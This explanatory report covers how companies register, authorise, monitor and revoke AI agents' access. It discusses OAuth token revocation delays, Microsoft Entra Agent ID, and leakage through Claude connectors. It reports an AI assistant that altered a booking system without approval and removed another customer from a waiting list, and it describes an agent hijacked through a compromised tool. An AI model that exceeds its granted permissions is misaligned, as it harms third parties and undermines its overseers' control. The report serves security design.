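# AI agents' access to company systems: control, traceability and proof of revocation

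## AI agents, their credentials and what a control plane does

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, usually by calling other systems. A support desk might run one that reads an employee's mailbox for complaints, queries the customer database to find each complainant's account, and files a ticket with the repairs team. To do this, the agent needs credentials, which are anything a system accepts as evidence of identity or permission, such as keys, tokens or certificates. The company that gives an agent credentials has to know that the agent exists, what it connects to, what it reads and who authorised it. At some point the company will also want to revoke the access, and it may have to prove to an auditor or a customer that the access has ended.

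Software holds far more corporate identities than people do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human one. *The Control Plane for AI Agents*, a guide from Fiddler AI, a vendor in this market, puts the ratio at 109 to 1. The ratios probably differ because the sources counted different things. Most of the difficulty with agents arises because they decide how to use their credentials as they run, while a conventional program uses its credentials in the order its programmer specified.

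### From consent to the call

If the employee on the support desk gave the agent the mailbox password, the agent could do everything in the mailbox that the employee can, until somebody changed the password. OAuth, a standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf, avoids this.

The agent's software sends the employee to the company's identity provider, the service that signs people and programs in and issues their credentials. The employee signs in and sees what the agent is requesting. By agreeing, the employee creates a grant, a recorded permission for the agent to use the account. The grant has a scope, which sets its limits, such as reading messages but not sending them. The identity provider then issues an access token, a usually short-lived credential that the agent presents with each request. It often also issues a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets the agent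 obtain new access tokens without asking the employee again. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for agents, describes the token as expressing the user's consent, its scope and its duration.

From then on, the employee does not have to do anything. To fetch the morning's mail, the agent sends a request with the access token attached, and the mail server checks the token and returns the messages. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the identity provider and gets a new access token.

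The agent might reach the database and the ticketing system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to tools and data sources. MCP also relies on OAuth, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). So the agent can hold several sets of tokens, each valid for one system.

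Permission to read a complaint in one system does not give an agent permission to copy it into a ticket in another system that outside contractors can see. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same point about documents in their survey of the research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, where they say that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. According to *Overlaying Governance*, scopes also have limits, because they constrain what an application may do for a user but do not define the user's own permissions. A scope called "read customer records" does not specify which customers, so the database needs its own rules for that.

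### Three ways to sign in

Suppose the agent reads the record of customer 4471 at 9:14. How the agent signed in determines what an investigator finds in the database log months later.

If the agent uses the employee's own authority, it cannot reach records that are closed to the employee. But the log contains the employee's name, and the entry may look exactly like one the employee made by hand. In that case, the employee cannot use the log to show that the agent did it.

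If the agent used a shared key, the log contains the key's label and little else that helps identify the agent. If five programs hold the same key, any of them could have made the query, and cancelling the key to stop one program also stops the other four. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that attackers can steal keys and tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share among agents or protect poorly.

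The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The log can then identify the agent, for example as "support-agent-17", and an administrator can block that agent without blocking others. But the log doesn't show who sent support-agent-17 to look at customer 4471 unless the entry also includes the employee's name. Traceability is the ability to connect an action to the agent that took it, the data it used and the person or body that authorised it, so the entry must name both the agent and the employee.

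OAuth lets an agent have its own identity and still work under authority that a person has delegated to it. Through its token exchange procedure, an identity provider can issue a token for the employee's authority with an extra field, "act", that names the acting party. Otsuka and colleagues treat such delegated authority as something that any kind of software identity can carry.

Few companies seem to treat AI agents as independent identities yet. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures according to which 21.9% of organisations do, 45.6% run agents on shared keys, and the rest use credentials inherited from humans. If the categories don't overlap, that last group is about a third of organisations.

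A log can correctly identify the agent behind each action and still not reveal an attack. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out those actions.

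### What a control plane does

The term "control plane" comes from network engineering. In a router, the control plane is the software that works out a route for each packet of data, and the data plane is the hardware that forwards the packets. Fiddler AI explains that engineers separate the two because the deciding part can be slow and complicated as long as the forwarding part stays simple and fast. For AI agents, the control plane means the systems that register agents and set and withdraw their permissions, as distinct from the systems where agents do their work.

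A control plane has four jobs. It registers the support agent, recording its owner and the systems it connects to. It authorises the agent to read customer records but not change them. It observes the agent, collecting enough about each call for somebody to reconstruct it later. Finally, it lets an administrator withdraw the agent's access when the support desk stops using it.

Vendors use the term more broadly. The research firm Forrester made it a market category in December 2025, and Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* lists inventory, policy, monitoring, coordination and auditing as key features, with no separate entry for withdrawal. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines it more broadly still, adding routing requests, managing agents' memory, handling failed calls and versioning agents, which covers most of what is needed to run agents.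 Fiddler AI complains that every vendor defines the term to fit what it already sells, which seems fair, although Fiddler AI is a vendor too. A buyer does better to ask which of the four jobs a product performs, and on which agents.

Registration is the job that buyers are most likely to overrate. A register can contain a complete and accurate entry for the support agent, marked "retired", while the agent's token still opens the customer database. NHI Mgmt Group, a trade body for software identities, argues in an analysis of a post by the vendor 1Kosmos that inventory and ownership records do not stop an agent from calling a new tool three months after it is registered. Both organisations have something to gain from this argument, but it holds because a list blocks a call only if another system checks the list before allowing the call.

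That other system is often a gateway, a checkpoint that allows or denies an agent's calls to tools and data. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide that predates the current interest in agents, distinguishes a policy decision point, which decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, from a policy enforcement point, which opens or shuts the connection. An enforcement point controls only the traffic that passes through it. If the support agent can also reach the database by an older route that avoids the gateway, a ban at the gateway does not block that route. Fiddler AI points out that a gateway monitoring only the traffic to and from the AI model picks up the model's decision to call a tool, but does not automatically pick up the call itself or the tool's response. Monitoring that collects records after the fact can raise an alarm but cannot block anything.

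The six agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key that is not in the register and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. The comparison matters because people create agents without registering them. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) reports that no standard yet exists for carrying a policy change, such as the removal of an agent's access to a tool, from the control plane to the systems that must apply it. Companies therefore still mostly build that link separately for each product. Vendors are developing products before the standard exists, and in Forrester's poll of 47 technology vendors, 92% had already assigned a named manager or team to agent governance or control plane features.

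### Zero trust, least privilege and why agents strain them

Two older security principles guide most of these designs. Least privilege means giving only the permissions the work requires. Zero trust means checking each access request instead of trusting anything because of its location or an earlier login.

NIST compares a network without zero trust to an airport where everyone in the departure area is trusted because they have passed one security checkpoint. Old corporate networks worked much like this, so an attacker who got past the checkpoint could move freely. Zero trust moves the checks closer to each resource and makes the trusted area as small as possible. NIST's principles grant access per session, and the evaluation behind it may have happened only "sometime recently". For agents, the six agencies go further and ask for a fresh check of identity and permission for each request.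 In their example, a customer-support agent relies on permissions cached at start-up. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent keeps invoking sensitive account functions based on a stale "allow" decision.

Least privilege is harder still, because it assumes that somebody can say in advance what the work requires. A payroll program's requirements can be read from its code, but an agent picks its own steps towards a goal the employee states. Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses the contents to another party. Both routes produce the report, but they need different permissions. Booth and colleagues treat this as an open question, asking the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at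 deployment. If an administrator grants too many permissions, the agent has authority it should not have, while granting too few means it keeps stopping to ask for more.

An incident in Australia in August 2026 illustrates what can go wrong when an agent's permissions are set too generously. An AI assistant trying to get its user into gym classes changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes this as an agent achieving the requested task in a way the user had not explicitly approved. Narrower permissions in the booking system could have prevented the removal if someone had anticipated that an assistant might tamper with the waiting list.

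Agents' speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. The six agencies warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. Companies have traditionally reviewed permissions periodically, assuming they will still exist at the next review. NHI Mgmt Group points out that an agent can acquire and use a permission within a single session, so it may be gone before anyone reviews it.

Delegation is the passing of limited authority from a person or agent to another agent. The support agent might leave the writing of tickets to a specialist agent, which might in turn call a translation tool. Ideally each recipient gets less authority than the one before, since each has a smaller job. OAuth does not guarantee this. Its tokens can record a chain of acting parties by nesting one "act" field inside another, but *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, points out that recording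 a chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a program may request and receive a token whose scope exceeds what an intermediary in the chain held. If the support agent had permission only to read customer records, the ticket-writing agent could in principle obtain permission to edit them. That paper is also more critical of the record itself, and holds that such tokens name the originating user but do not natively show the chain. Either way, a company that wants authority to shrink at each step has to enforce that itself.

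### Expiry, revocation and the 55 minutes in between

A token can stop working because it expires, at a time the issuer set in advance, or because somebody revokes it, which means withdrawing its authority before then. Whether revocation has any immediate effect depends on the server that receives the token.

Many access tokens are self-contained. The identity provider writes the permissions and expiry time into the token and adds a cryptographic signature. The database server can then check the signature and expiry time and decide whether to allow access without contacting another system. This is fast, but the server receives no notice of a revocation unless somebody builds a separate channel for it.

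Suppose an identity provider issues a 60-minute token at 9:00 and an administrator revokes it at 9:05. The token's signature still verifies and its expiry time is still 10:00, so a server that checks only the signature and expiry will accept it for 55 more minutes. An agent that makes one call a second can make 3,300 calls in that time.

The window is the time the token has left when the administrator revokes it. If revocation comes at a random moment, the window averages half the token's lifetime, or 30 minutes here. Shorter lifetimes shrink it, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard on the subject, offers short-lived tokens as one way to limit the damage. The administrator must also revoke the refresh token, or the agent will use it to fetch a new access token. The standard allows a server to cancel the refresh token when somebody revokes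 the access token, but doesn't require it.

Alternatively, the database server can check every token it receives with the issuer. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the server sends the token to the issuer, which checks whether the token has expired or been revoked and replies that it is active or not. After 9:05 the reply is "not active" and the next call fails.

Querying the issuer on every call adds network traffic and load on the issuer, and each call has to wait for a reply. A thousand agents making one call a second would send the issuer a thousand queries a second. If the issuer goes down, the database must either reject every request or accept tokens unchecked. To reduce the load, a server may store each reply and reuse it for a while, but a revoked token then continues to work until the stored reply expires. Richer leaves the storage time to the designer's judgement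 and notes that highly sensitive environments can choose not to store replies.

For one agent making one call a second, the options compare roughly like this:

| How the server checks the token | How long a revoked token can still work | Requests to the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry, 60-minute token | Up to 60 minutes (55 if revoked at minute 5) | 1 refresh |
| Signature and expiry, 5-minute token | Up to 5 minutes | 12 refreshes |
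| Asks the issuer, stores the reply for 60 seconds | Up to 1 minute | 60 queries |
| Asks the issuer on every call | Only as long as the issuer takes to update its own records | 3,600 queries |

Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge the delay in the last row, during which some of an issuer's servers may have registered a revocation while others have not.

The administrator's screen may show none of this. Under the same standard, a server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one. AuthHero, a sign-in server, accepts requests to revoke an access token and returns the success code without looking up the token. Its documentation explains this and advises administrators to revoke the session or the refresh token and let the access token expire. Anyone who read only the response code would think the access had ended. The same caution applies to revocation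 messages between systems, such as those proposed in *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026).

When an administrator revokes the support agent's access at 9:05, the identity provider's log can show whether the revocation was ordered. Showing that it was enforced requires evidence from the mail server, the database and the ticketing system that each refused the agent's calls from a known moment onward, since each may check tokens differently.

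Effects can still occur under an agent's old authority after its access is revoked. An effect is a change that an agent makes outside itself, such as writing a file or a database row. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans, and that a queued message can remain after the approval behind it has ended. All three servers might be refusing the support agent by 9:06 while a ticket it queued at 9:04 is still waiting to go out at noon.

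## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: a register of agents with named owners

Microsoft Entra is the identity provider behind Microsoft 365, so it signs employees in to their email, files and meetings. Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Each agent gets its own identity in the company's directory, and someone must be responsible for that identity. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* dates the general release to 1 May 2026.

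Entra has an advantage over a plain inventory because it also issues tokens. When an administrator disables an agent, Entra rejects its next token request. The agent may still have access through tokens it already holds or credentials that Entra didn't issue.

### Four objects for one agent

Suppose a company runs twenty support agents, each with access to a mailbox, the customer database and the ticketing system. Microsoft represents agents like these with four kinds of object.

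The agent identity blueprint is a template that holds the credentials and policies for every agent identity made from it, so one blueprint could serve all twenty agents. When the company adds the blueprint to its tenant (its own directory within Entra), Entra creates a blueprint principal there. The principal acquires tokens and creates identities on the blueprint's behalf, and its name is the one that appears in the audit logs. A blueprint can serve several tenants, each with its own principal.

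Each agent works under its own agent identity. The company would have twenty of these, each with its own permissions. The fourth object, the agent's user account, is optional. Microsoft lets a company pair an agent identity with a user account for systems that accept only user accounts. An agent that needed its own mailbox would have one.

Entra already used an object called a service principal to represent an ordinary application when somebody grants it permissions. Microsoft advises against using service principals for agents because they don't enforce sponsorship or provide agent-specific audit entries. Microsoft nevertheless built agent identities on the same infrastructure, which affects both the logs and the speed of revocation.

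An agent identity has no password or key of its own. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes a two-step sign-in that uses the blueprint's credential instead. The software running support-agent-17 first presents the credential to Entra and receives an exchange token for that one identity. It then presents the exchange token and receives an access token for the customer database.

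The company can grant permissions to support-agent-17 directly, but according to Microsoft, the agent also inherits OAuth permissions granted to its blueprint. An administrator who wants to know what support-agent-17 may do has to check both the agent identity and the blueprint.

### Who answers for the agent

Entra divides what most people would call an agent's owner into two roles. According to Microsoft, an owner is a technical administrator who can change the agent's settings, manage credentials and appoint other owners. A sponsor is a business representative, such as the head of the support desk, who decides whether the company still needs the agent. Sponsors can disable an agent, change its sponsors or delete it in a way that can be reversed, but they cannot change its settings. Entra also has managers, who can request access for an agent's user account but cannot disable or delete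 the agent.

When somebody creates a blueprint or an agent identity, Entra requires a sponsor, who can judge the agent's purpose. Technical owners are optional, so an agent may have none. The sponsor can also be a group, in which case every member has sponsor rights. That helps when one person is on holiday, but a company that wants a single accountable person has to make its own rule.

Sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it. Microsoft's documentation used to state that they could do both. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to that documentation, recorded the correction on 4 September 2026. If a sponsor disables an agent by mistake, an owner or administrator has to re-enable it. This seems sensible, since disabling an agent by mistake usually does less harm than re-enabling one by mistake.

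### From creation to the sponsor's departure

A developer begins by creating the blueprint. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, any user in the tenant can do this when the tenant setting "Users can create agent blueprints" is on. Otherwise, the developer needs the Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role.

The developer then creates support-agent-17 from the blueprint. If the developer names no sponsor, Entra normally makes the developer the sponsor. That satisfies the requirement, but a year later the developer may not know whether the support desk still uses the agent. The head of the support desk would be a better sponsor.

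Next the agent needs permissions. The sponsor can request an access package, a bundle of permissions that the company grants under a set policy, and give a business reason for it. According to Microsoft, the agent's entry in the register lists its status, blueprint, owners, sponsors, permissions and logs. This covers much of what an investigator would want to know about who authorised the agent, provided the entry names the right people.

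Before issuing a token, Entra applies conditional access, a set of if-then rules about who may reach what. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* gives the example of blocking every agent that carries the label "Confidential". Which rules apply depends on whose token the agent is requesting:

- When support-agent-17 reads the employee's mailbox on the employee's behalf, the token belongs to the employee. Rules aimed at the agent do not apply, and a rule about network location checks where the employee signed in, not where the agent runs.
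- When it queries the customer database as itself, the token belongs to the agent identity. Rules aimed at the identity or its blueprint apply, and the only control available is to block access, since nobody is present to pass an extra check.
- If it has a user account and works through that, the token belongs to the account. Administrators can set rules only for all such accounts together, and a rule aimed at the blueprint does not cover them.

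An administrator who blocks support-agent-17 by name could therefore leave its mailbox access in place. Microsoft advises companies to write policies for all three patterns.

Entra logs the agent's sign-ins. Microsoft acknowledges that audit logs do not separate agents from other identities by default. An action by an agent identity appears under a service principal, and an action by an agent's user account appears under a user. Investigators can identify agents by looking up the object's ID or by checking the "agentType" field, which Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes. The activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data, don't separate agents either, so investigators have to match those logs against the sign-in logs.

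Even with a perfect match, the sign-in log can show that support-agent-17 obtained a token for the customer database at 9:00, but not that it read the record of customer 4471 at 9:14. For that, the company needs the database's own log.

When a sponsor such as the head of the support desk resigns, Microsoft offers workflows that notify the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors and automatically transfer the sponsorship, according to its summary of the release. The agent still has a sponsor on record, but the new sponsor may never have heard of it. Newer lifecycle policies can require someone to reconfirm an agent periodically and can act against agents that fall below a minimum number of sponsors.

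Another new policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to enable the policy and, because owners are optional, can name a fallback recipient for the notices. The policy should catch forgotten agents that have stopped running, but it would miss an unneeded agent that still queries the database every night, because that agent is active.

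Several of these features were still in preview in November 2026, meaning that customers could try them before the final release. The middle column of this table lists features that Microsoft documents without a preview label. The information on previews comes from the same release summary, Entra Diff's log and Microsoft's announcements at its Ignite conference (Microsoft, 2026; Microsoft, 2026).

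| Stage | General release | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Blueprints and agent identities | Creation wizard; Entra identities for agents on more partner platforms |
| Permission | Access packages | Time-limited privileged access for agents |
| Conditional access | Policies and templates for agents | Policy plans that apply shared requirements across identities |
| Logging | Sign-in and audit logs | Health alerts for agent sign-ins |
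| Sponsorship and inactivity | Workflows that transfer sponsorship | Lifecycle policies; default inactivity policy |

Conditional access for agents needs an additional licence. Entra Diff's log lists either Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 with at least Entra P1 or Microsoft 365 E3.

### What disabling stops, and how fast

An administrator, owner or sponsor can disable support-agent-17 alone. Disabling its blueprint instead stops all twenty support agents, and Microsoft promises that this "instantly shuts down all associated agents". In its instructions for disabling, Microsoft says only that a disabled identity cannot receive tokens or authenticate, and does not mention tokens that Entra has already issued.

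Ordinary applications are the nearest guide to what happens to tokens already issued. Microsoft explains that when somebody deactivates an application, Entra refuses new tokens but existing ones remain valid for their configured lifetime. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) gives that lifetime as 60 or 90 minutes. If support-agent-17 obtained its database token at 9:00 and an administrator disabled the agent at 9:05, the token could work until 10:00 or 10:30.

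Entra can sometimes end access sooner through continuous access evaluation, which lets a service reject a token before it expires if a critical event occurs, such as the disabling of a service principal. For software identities, this works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the application's developers have opted in, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. That page covers the service principals of a company's own applications but does not mention agent identities. Agent identities may be covered too, since they share the infrastructure, but a company should test this before relying on it.

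Where the mechanism works, Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. The customer database is not part of Microsoft Graph, so the early cut-off would not help there. "Instantly" is therefore accurate only for the refusal of new tokens.

Disabling can also cause problems. A blueprint used in several tenants can be disabled in all of them, which can break agents elsewhere. Some Microsoft products built to use an agent identity may fail when it is disabled. Others may keep running under a standard service principal, which lacks the agent-specific tracking and controls and is harder to recognise as an agent's identity. Anybody disabling an identity should check afterwards whether a product has switched to a service principal.

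Microsoft provides three conditional access policies for an emergency that affects every agent. One blocks agent identities, another blocks agents' user accounts, and the third stops people from signing in to agents or having agents act for them. A complete halt requires all three. Microsoft recommends first running each policy in report-only mode, which records what it would have blocked without blocking it. A company that waits for an incident to test the policies must either skip the trial or let the agents keep running during it.

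According to Microsoft, an owner can restore an agent identity for 30 days after an ordinary deletion. If the agent had a user account, that account stays in the tenant after the identity is deleted. Microsoft states that the account cannot authenticate, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, so an administrator has to remove it by hand. Until then, an auditor who counted user accounts would see the deleted agent as live.

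### Keys and agents outside the register

Suppose the support agent files its tickets with an API key, a fixed string that the ticketing company issued. Entra did not issue the key and does not detect its use. Microsoft's guidance on conditional access warns that an agent using an API key bypasses Entra's sign-in and token process. Even if an administrator disables support-agent-17 and its blueprint, the agent can still file tickets until somebody cancels the key at the ticketing company.

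Some agents in the directory have no agent identity. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents, created them as ordinary service principals. An administrator can find and disable these like any other application, but Entra does not require them to have a sponsor. In August 2026, Microsoft began letting companies migrate their Copilot Studio agents, and in September it started automatic migrations.

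Microsoft is also trying to register agents from other companies' platforms. Its wider management product, Agent 365, launched in May 2026, and by November organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it. At Ignite, Microsoft announced that connected agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others would automatically receive Entra identities, with the rollout due to finish in December. This should make inventories more complete, but it does not put every credential those agents hold under Entra's control, because conditional access protects only resources that rely on Entra for sign-in.

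Some agents are not registered anywhere, and a November 2026 survey suggests that they are common even where security leaders believe they have a complete list. The survey platform Gather questioned 214 leaders for a company called NewCore. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most of them felt sure they could name all the AI agents in use at their companies. Six in ten of those who felt sure had discovered at least one agent in the past year that was unapproved or unknown to security.

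Two out of three leaders could not cut off an agent with a single action. Most companies let agents sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for, and most used three or more sign-in methods, so the same agent could appear under a different identity in each system. Only a third limited an agent's permissions to its current task. At more than a quarter of the companies, agents already did most of their work without human approval.

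Other surveys found similar results, although vendors were involved in most of them and the questions differ. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents and 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 leaders for the security vendor Cequence. In that survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% had done the work to ensure it.

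The Gather result most relevant to Entra's design is that companies where each agent had a named owner were nearly three times as likely to be able to shut one off in a single step. NewCore's chief executive, who advocates control through the identity provider, argues that the owner's name should be recorded on the agent's identity there, so that shutting the agent down takes one action and everyone knows whom to call.

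The survey shows only a correlation, and Zorz notes that it cannot establish which came first. Naming owners may lead companies to build an off switch. But a company with few agents or a well-staffed security team might find it easy to do both, and a company that already had a single identity system might find owners easier to record. It is also unclear what leaders mean by cutting an agent off in one move. An administrator who clicks "Disable" in Entra has made one move, but the agent may still hold a valid database token and a ticketing key.

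### The case for one register, and the risk it concentrates

A central register helps most during an incident. Without one, an investigator who suspects support-agent-17 has to search several platforms' consoles, find out which names the agent uses in each, and locate somebody who knows what it is for. Microsoft compares an agent's identity to the identification number that a factory stamps on each car. Entra can also refuse a token to any identity in the register. A spreadsheet cannot do that, and as NewCore's chief executive points out, it goes out of date the day an owner leaves. His rule is "no owner, no credential", which a company can enforce only if the system that records owners also controls credentials.

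The objection to this design is that all twenty support agents depend on the blueprint's credentials, even though they have separate identities and permissions. Compass Security warns that a compromise of those credentials may affect every agent identity under the blueprint. Datadog Security Labs makes the same point about anyone who gains control of the blueprint, and adds that the damage can extend to several tenants if they share it. Twenty agents with unrelated keys would be harder to manage, but stealing one key would give access to only one agent.

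A blueprint's owners can manage its credentials, and an Agent ID Administrator can disable agents across the tenant. Entra's administrative units let a company confine an administrator to part of its directory, but the company cannot add agent identities or blueprints to them. It also cannot define a narrower custom role for managing agents. Microsoft suggests assigning owners to individual agents instead, which limits who can manage each one but does not reduce the powers of the tenant-wide role.

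A defender of the register can reply that limiting what each key opens does not by itself make scattered keys safer. Companies lose track of them, several programs may share one, and nobody may know which keys to cancel after a theft. A company can guard a few blueprints much more closely than hundreds of keys. It can also remove some stored secrets, as Microsoft now does for supported connections between Agent 365 and other platforms.

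The company can also divide the risk by giving agents separate blueprints. If all twenty support agents share a blueprint, the company can disable them all with one action, but one stolen credential exposes them all. With twenty blueprints, a stolen credential would expose only one agent, but the company would have more credentials to look after. It could still block the whole group by giving the agents a common label and writing a conditional access policy for that label. The policy would not cover mailboxes the agents read on employees' behalf, or any user accounts the agents have, so those would need separate policies.

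The reply seems right for blueprints, provided the company divides them by purpose and does not put every agent under one. It is weaker for administrators. Entra's time-limited privileges can ensure that an administrator holds a powerful role only while using it, which shortens the time in which somebody could misuse it. But while the role is active, it still covers every agent in the tenant.

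## Company data connected to a personal AI account

An employee can connect a company system to an AI account that the company does not own, and the connection may not appear in the company's register of agents. In July 2026 the security vendor Bold Security described how this can happen with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In its example, the company has approved the connection to Claude, the employee is entitled to read the messages, the consent screen is genuine, and nobody steals a password.

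Claude connects to outside services such as Slack and Gmail through connectors, which are ready-made MCP links. On a company plan, an administrator chooses which connectors employees may use. But Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* points out that this choice does not control which Claude account gets the connection.

### One consent screen for every Claude account

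In the example, John Smith works at Acme, which has approved the Slack connector. John has a personal Claude account under a Gmail address and adds the Slack connector while using that account. The browser first goes to a proxy server that Anthropic runs between Claude and outside services, which redirects it to Slack. Slack then shows a prompt requesting access for Claude to Acme's Slack, and John approves it.

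The proxy then collects an access token from Slack and stores it under the personal Claude account. The token never passes through John's browser, which receives only a message that the connection succeeded. When John later asks Claude about a project, the proxy attaches the token to Claude's request and forwards the request to Slack. The proxy also renews the access, so John does not have to consent again.

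People can easily connect company data to a personal AI account by accident. Some keep a work browser window and a personal one side by side, each signed in to a different Claude account, and Slack's consent screen looks the same in both. A mistake is less likely in Claude's desktop app, which requires the Claude account in the browser to match the one in the app, but John could still make the connection there on purpose.

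Slack cannot warn John because the proxy sends the same client ID (the requesting application's identifier) for every Claude user. OAuth shows Slack which application is requesting access and which Slack user is approving it, but not which account that user has with the application.

| Party | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | John's Acme account, and Claude as the application | The Claude account behind the request |
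| Anthropic | John's personal Claude account, and the Acme address if Slack shares it | Whether Acme would approve of this use |
| Acme's Slack administrators | John's use of Claude with Slack | The Claude account that receives the messages |
| Acme's Claude administrators | Connections in Acme's own Claude organisation | John's personal account and its connections |

Slack therefore has the record of the grant, and Anthropic has the token. Acme can see from Slack that John connected Claude, but Slack would show the same thing if he had used the work account.

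Other products have the same problem. An experienced member of the Atlassian Community forum (2026) explained that Atlassian's MCP controls filter by domain, so they cannot distinguish a personal Claude account from a company one. In Cursor Forum's *Security Incident*, a user of the coding tool Cursor described connecting a personal Cursor account to the employer's Linear, a project tracker, and later receiving a company Cursor account. The user disconnected Linear and reconnected it from the new account, but new agents kept appearing in the personal one.

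Once the messages are in John's personal chats, Acme has little control over them. John can read the chat history on any device, even after leaving the company. Claude could also pass the data to other services that are connected to the personal account and that Acme has never vetted.

Bold Security adds that the company's no-training terms no longer cover the data. However, according to *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Anthropic does not train its models on data from the Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors. But if a user on a consumer plan has allowed training on chats, Anthropic may train on text the user pastes from those services and on answers in which Claude includes specific information from them.

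### Blocking the connection at Anthropic

Bold Security, which sells software that runs on employees' devices, argues that only such software can distinguish the two accounts. It leaves out Anthropic, which knows the Claude account and can often learn the Slack account too.

By early June, before Bold Security published its finding, Anthropic offered a setting that uses this information. A company on the Enterprise plan first proves that it owns its email domain. Then, according to Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise*, only Claude accounts in the company's organisation can connect a supported service using an address on that domain. If John tried to connect Acme's Slack to the personal account, the attempt would fail and he would see a message to use the organisation's Claude account.

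The setting covers 21 connectors, including Slack, Gmail and Microsoft 365. It has some large gaps:

- It applies only to new connections, so anything John connected earlier stays connected.
- It does not notify administrators of blocked attempts.
- If a service does not share the identity of the account, as happens with some Canva education accounts, Claude allows the connection.

Anthropic says the setting guards against accidents, not deliberate data movement. Even so, it would have stopped Bold Security's main example. The security vendor PromptArmor notes that employees can still connect company data through connectors the setting does not cover, or upload it to an account under a personal email address.

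### What a stolen Claude session can reach

In late August 2026, Anthropic began signing some users out of Claude because a criminal had stolen their login sessions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the thefts to infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and browser data. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

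Two-factor authentication did not protect these users because it applies only at login. After login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use the account without logging in.

The thieves used Claude capacity that the victims had paid for. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reproduces the warning, which told users that this was probably why their usage limits had seemed to refill and then drain. Neither Zorz nor Malwarebytes reports that the thieves read anyone's connected mail or files.

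Storing the Slack token on Anthropic's servers keeps it away from malware on John's computer. But the proxy attaches the token to requests from John's Claude account, so a thief with John's session might still have been able to search Acme's Slack through Claude. The thief could also read old chats that contain company data. By default, Claude asks for approval before sending an email through Gmail, but the thief would see the request and could approve it.

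Signing John out of Claude also cuts the thief off from the connected services, because the thief never had the Slack or Google token, only a way to make Claude use it. A thief who takes tokens from a supplier's servers does not depend on a user's session.

The connectors' access grants probably remain in place after the sessions end. Anthropic told users in its warning that it had ended the sessions involved and removed their payment cards, but it did not mention connectors. According to its instructions for the Google connectors, users disconnect them separately, in Claude or in their Google account. The old connections will therefore probably still work when John signs in again. If the malware is still on the computer, it can copy the new cookie and give the thief the same access again, which is one reason Anthropic told victims to remove the malware first.

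The malware may also have copied John's Google cookie, and signing out of Claude doesn't invalidate it. An administrator can reset the cookies of a company Google account, but ending current Gmail sessions can take up to an hour, according to Google's *Manage a user's security settings*. Google lists revoking outside applications' access as an additional step. To clean up fully, the company may have to end the Claude and Google sessions and then revoke that access.

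Anthropic warned the affected users, so if the stolen session belonged to John's personal account, Acme might never learn that a thief could have read its Slack messages.

### Can administrators see and revoke the grants?

In Google Workspace, the company version of Gmail and Drive, administrators can see and revoke the connected grants, although the press claimed they could do neither.

An administrator can open John's security page in the Google console to see every outside application with access to his account, what data each one can reach and when John authorised it. The administrator can remove Claude from the list, but Google describes this removal as temporary because John can restore the access by signing in to the application again. To prevent that, the administrator has to block the application or allow only applications on an approved list.

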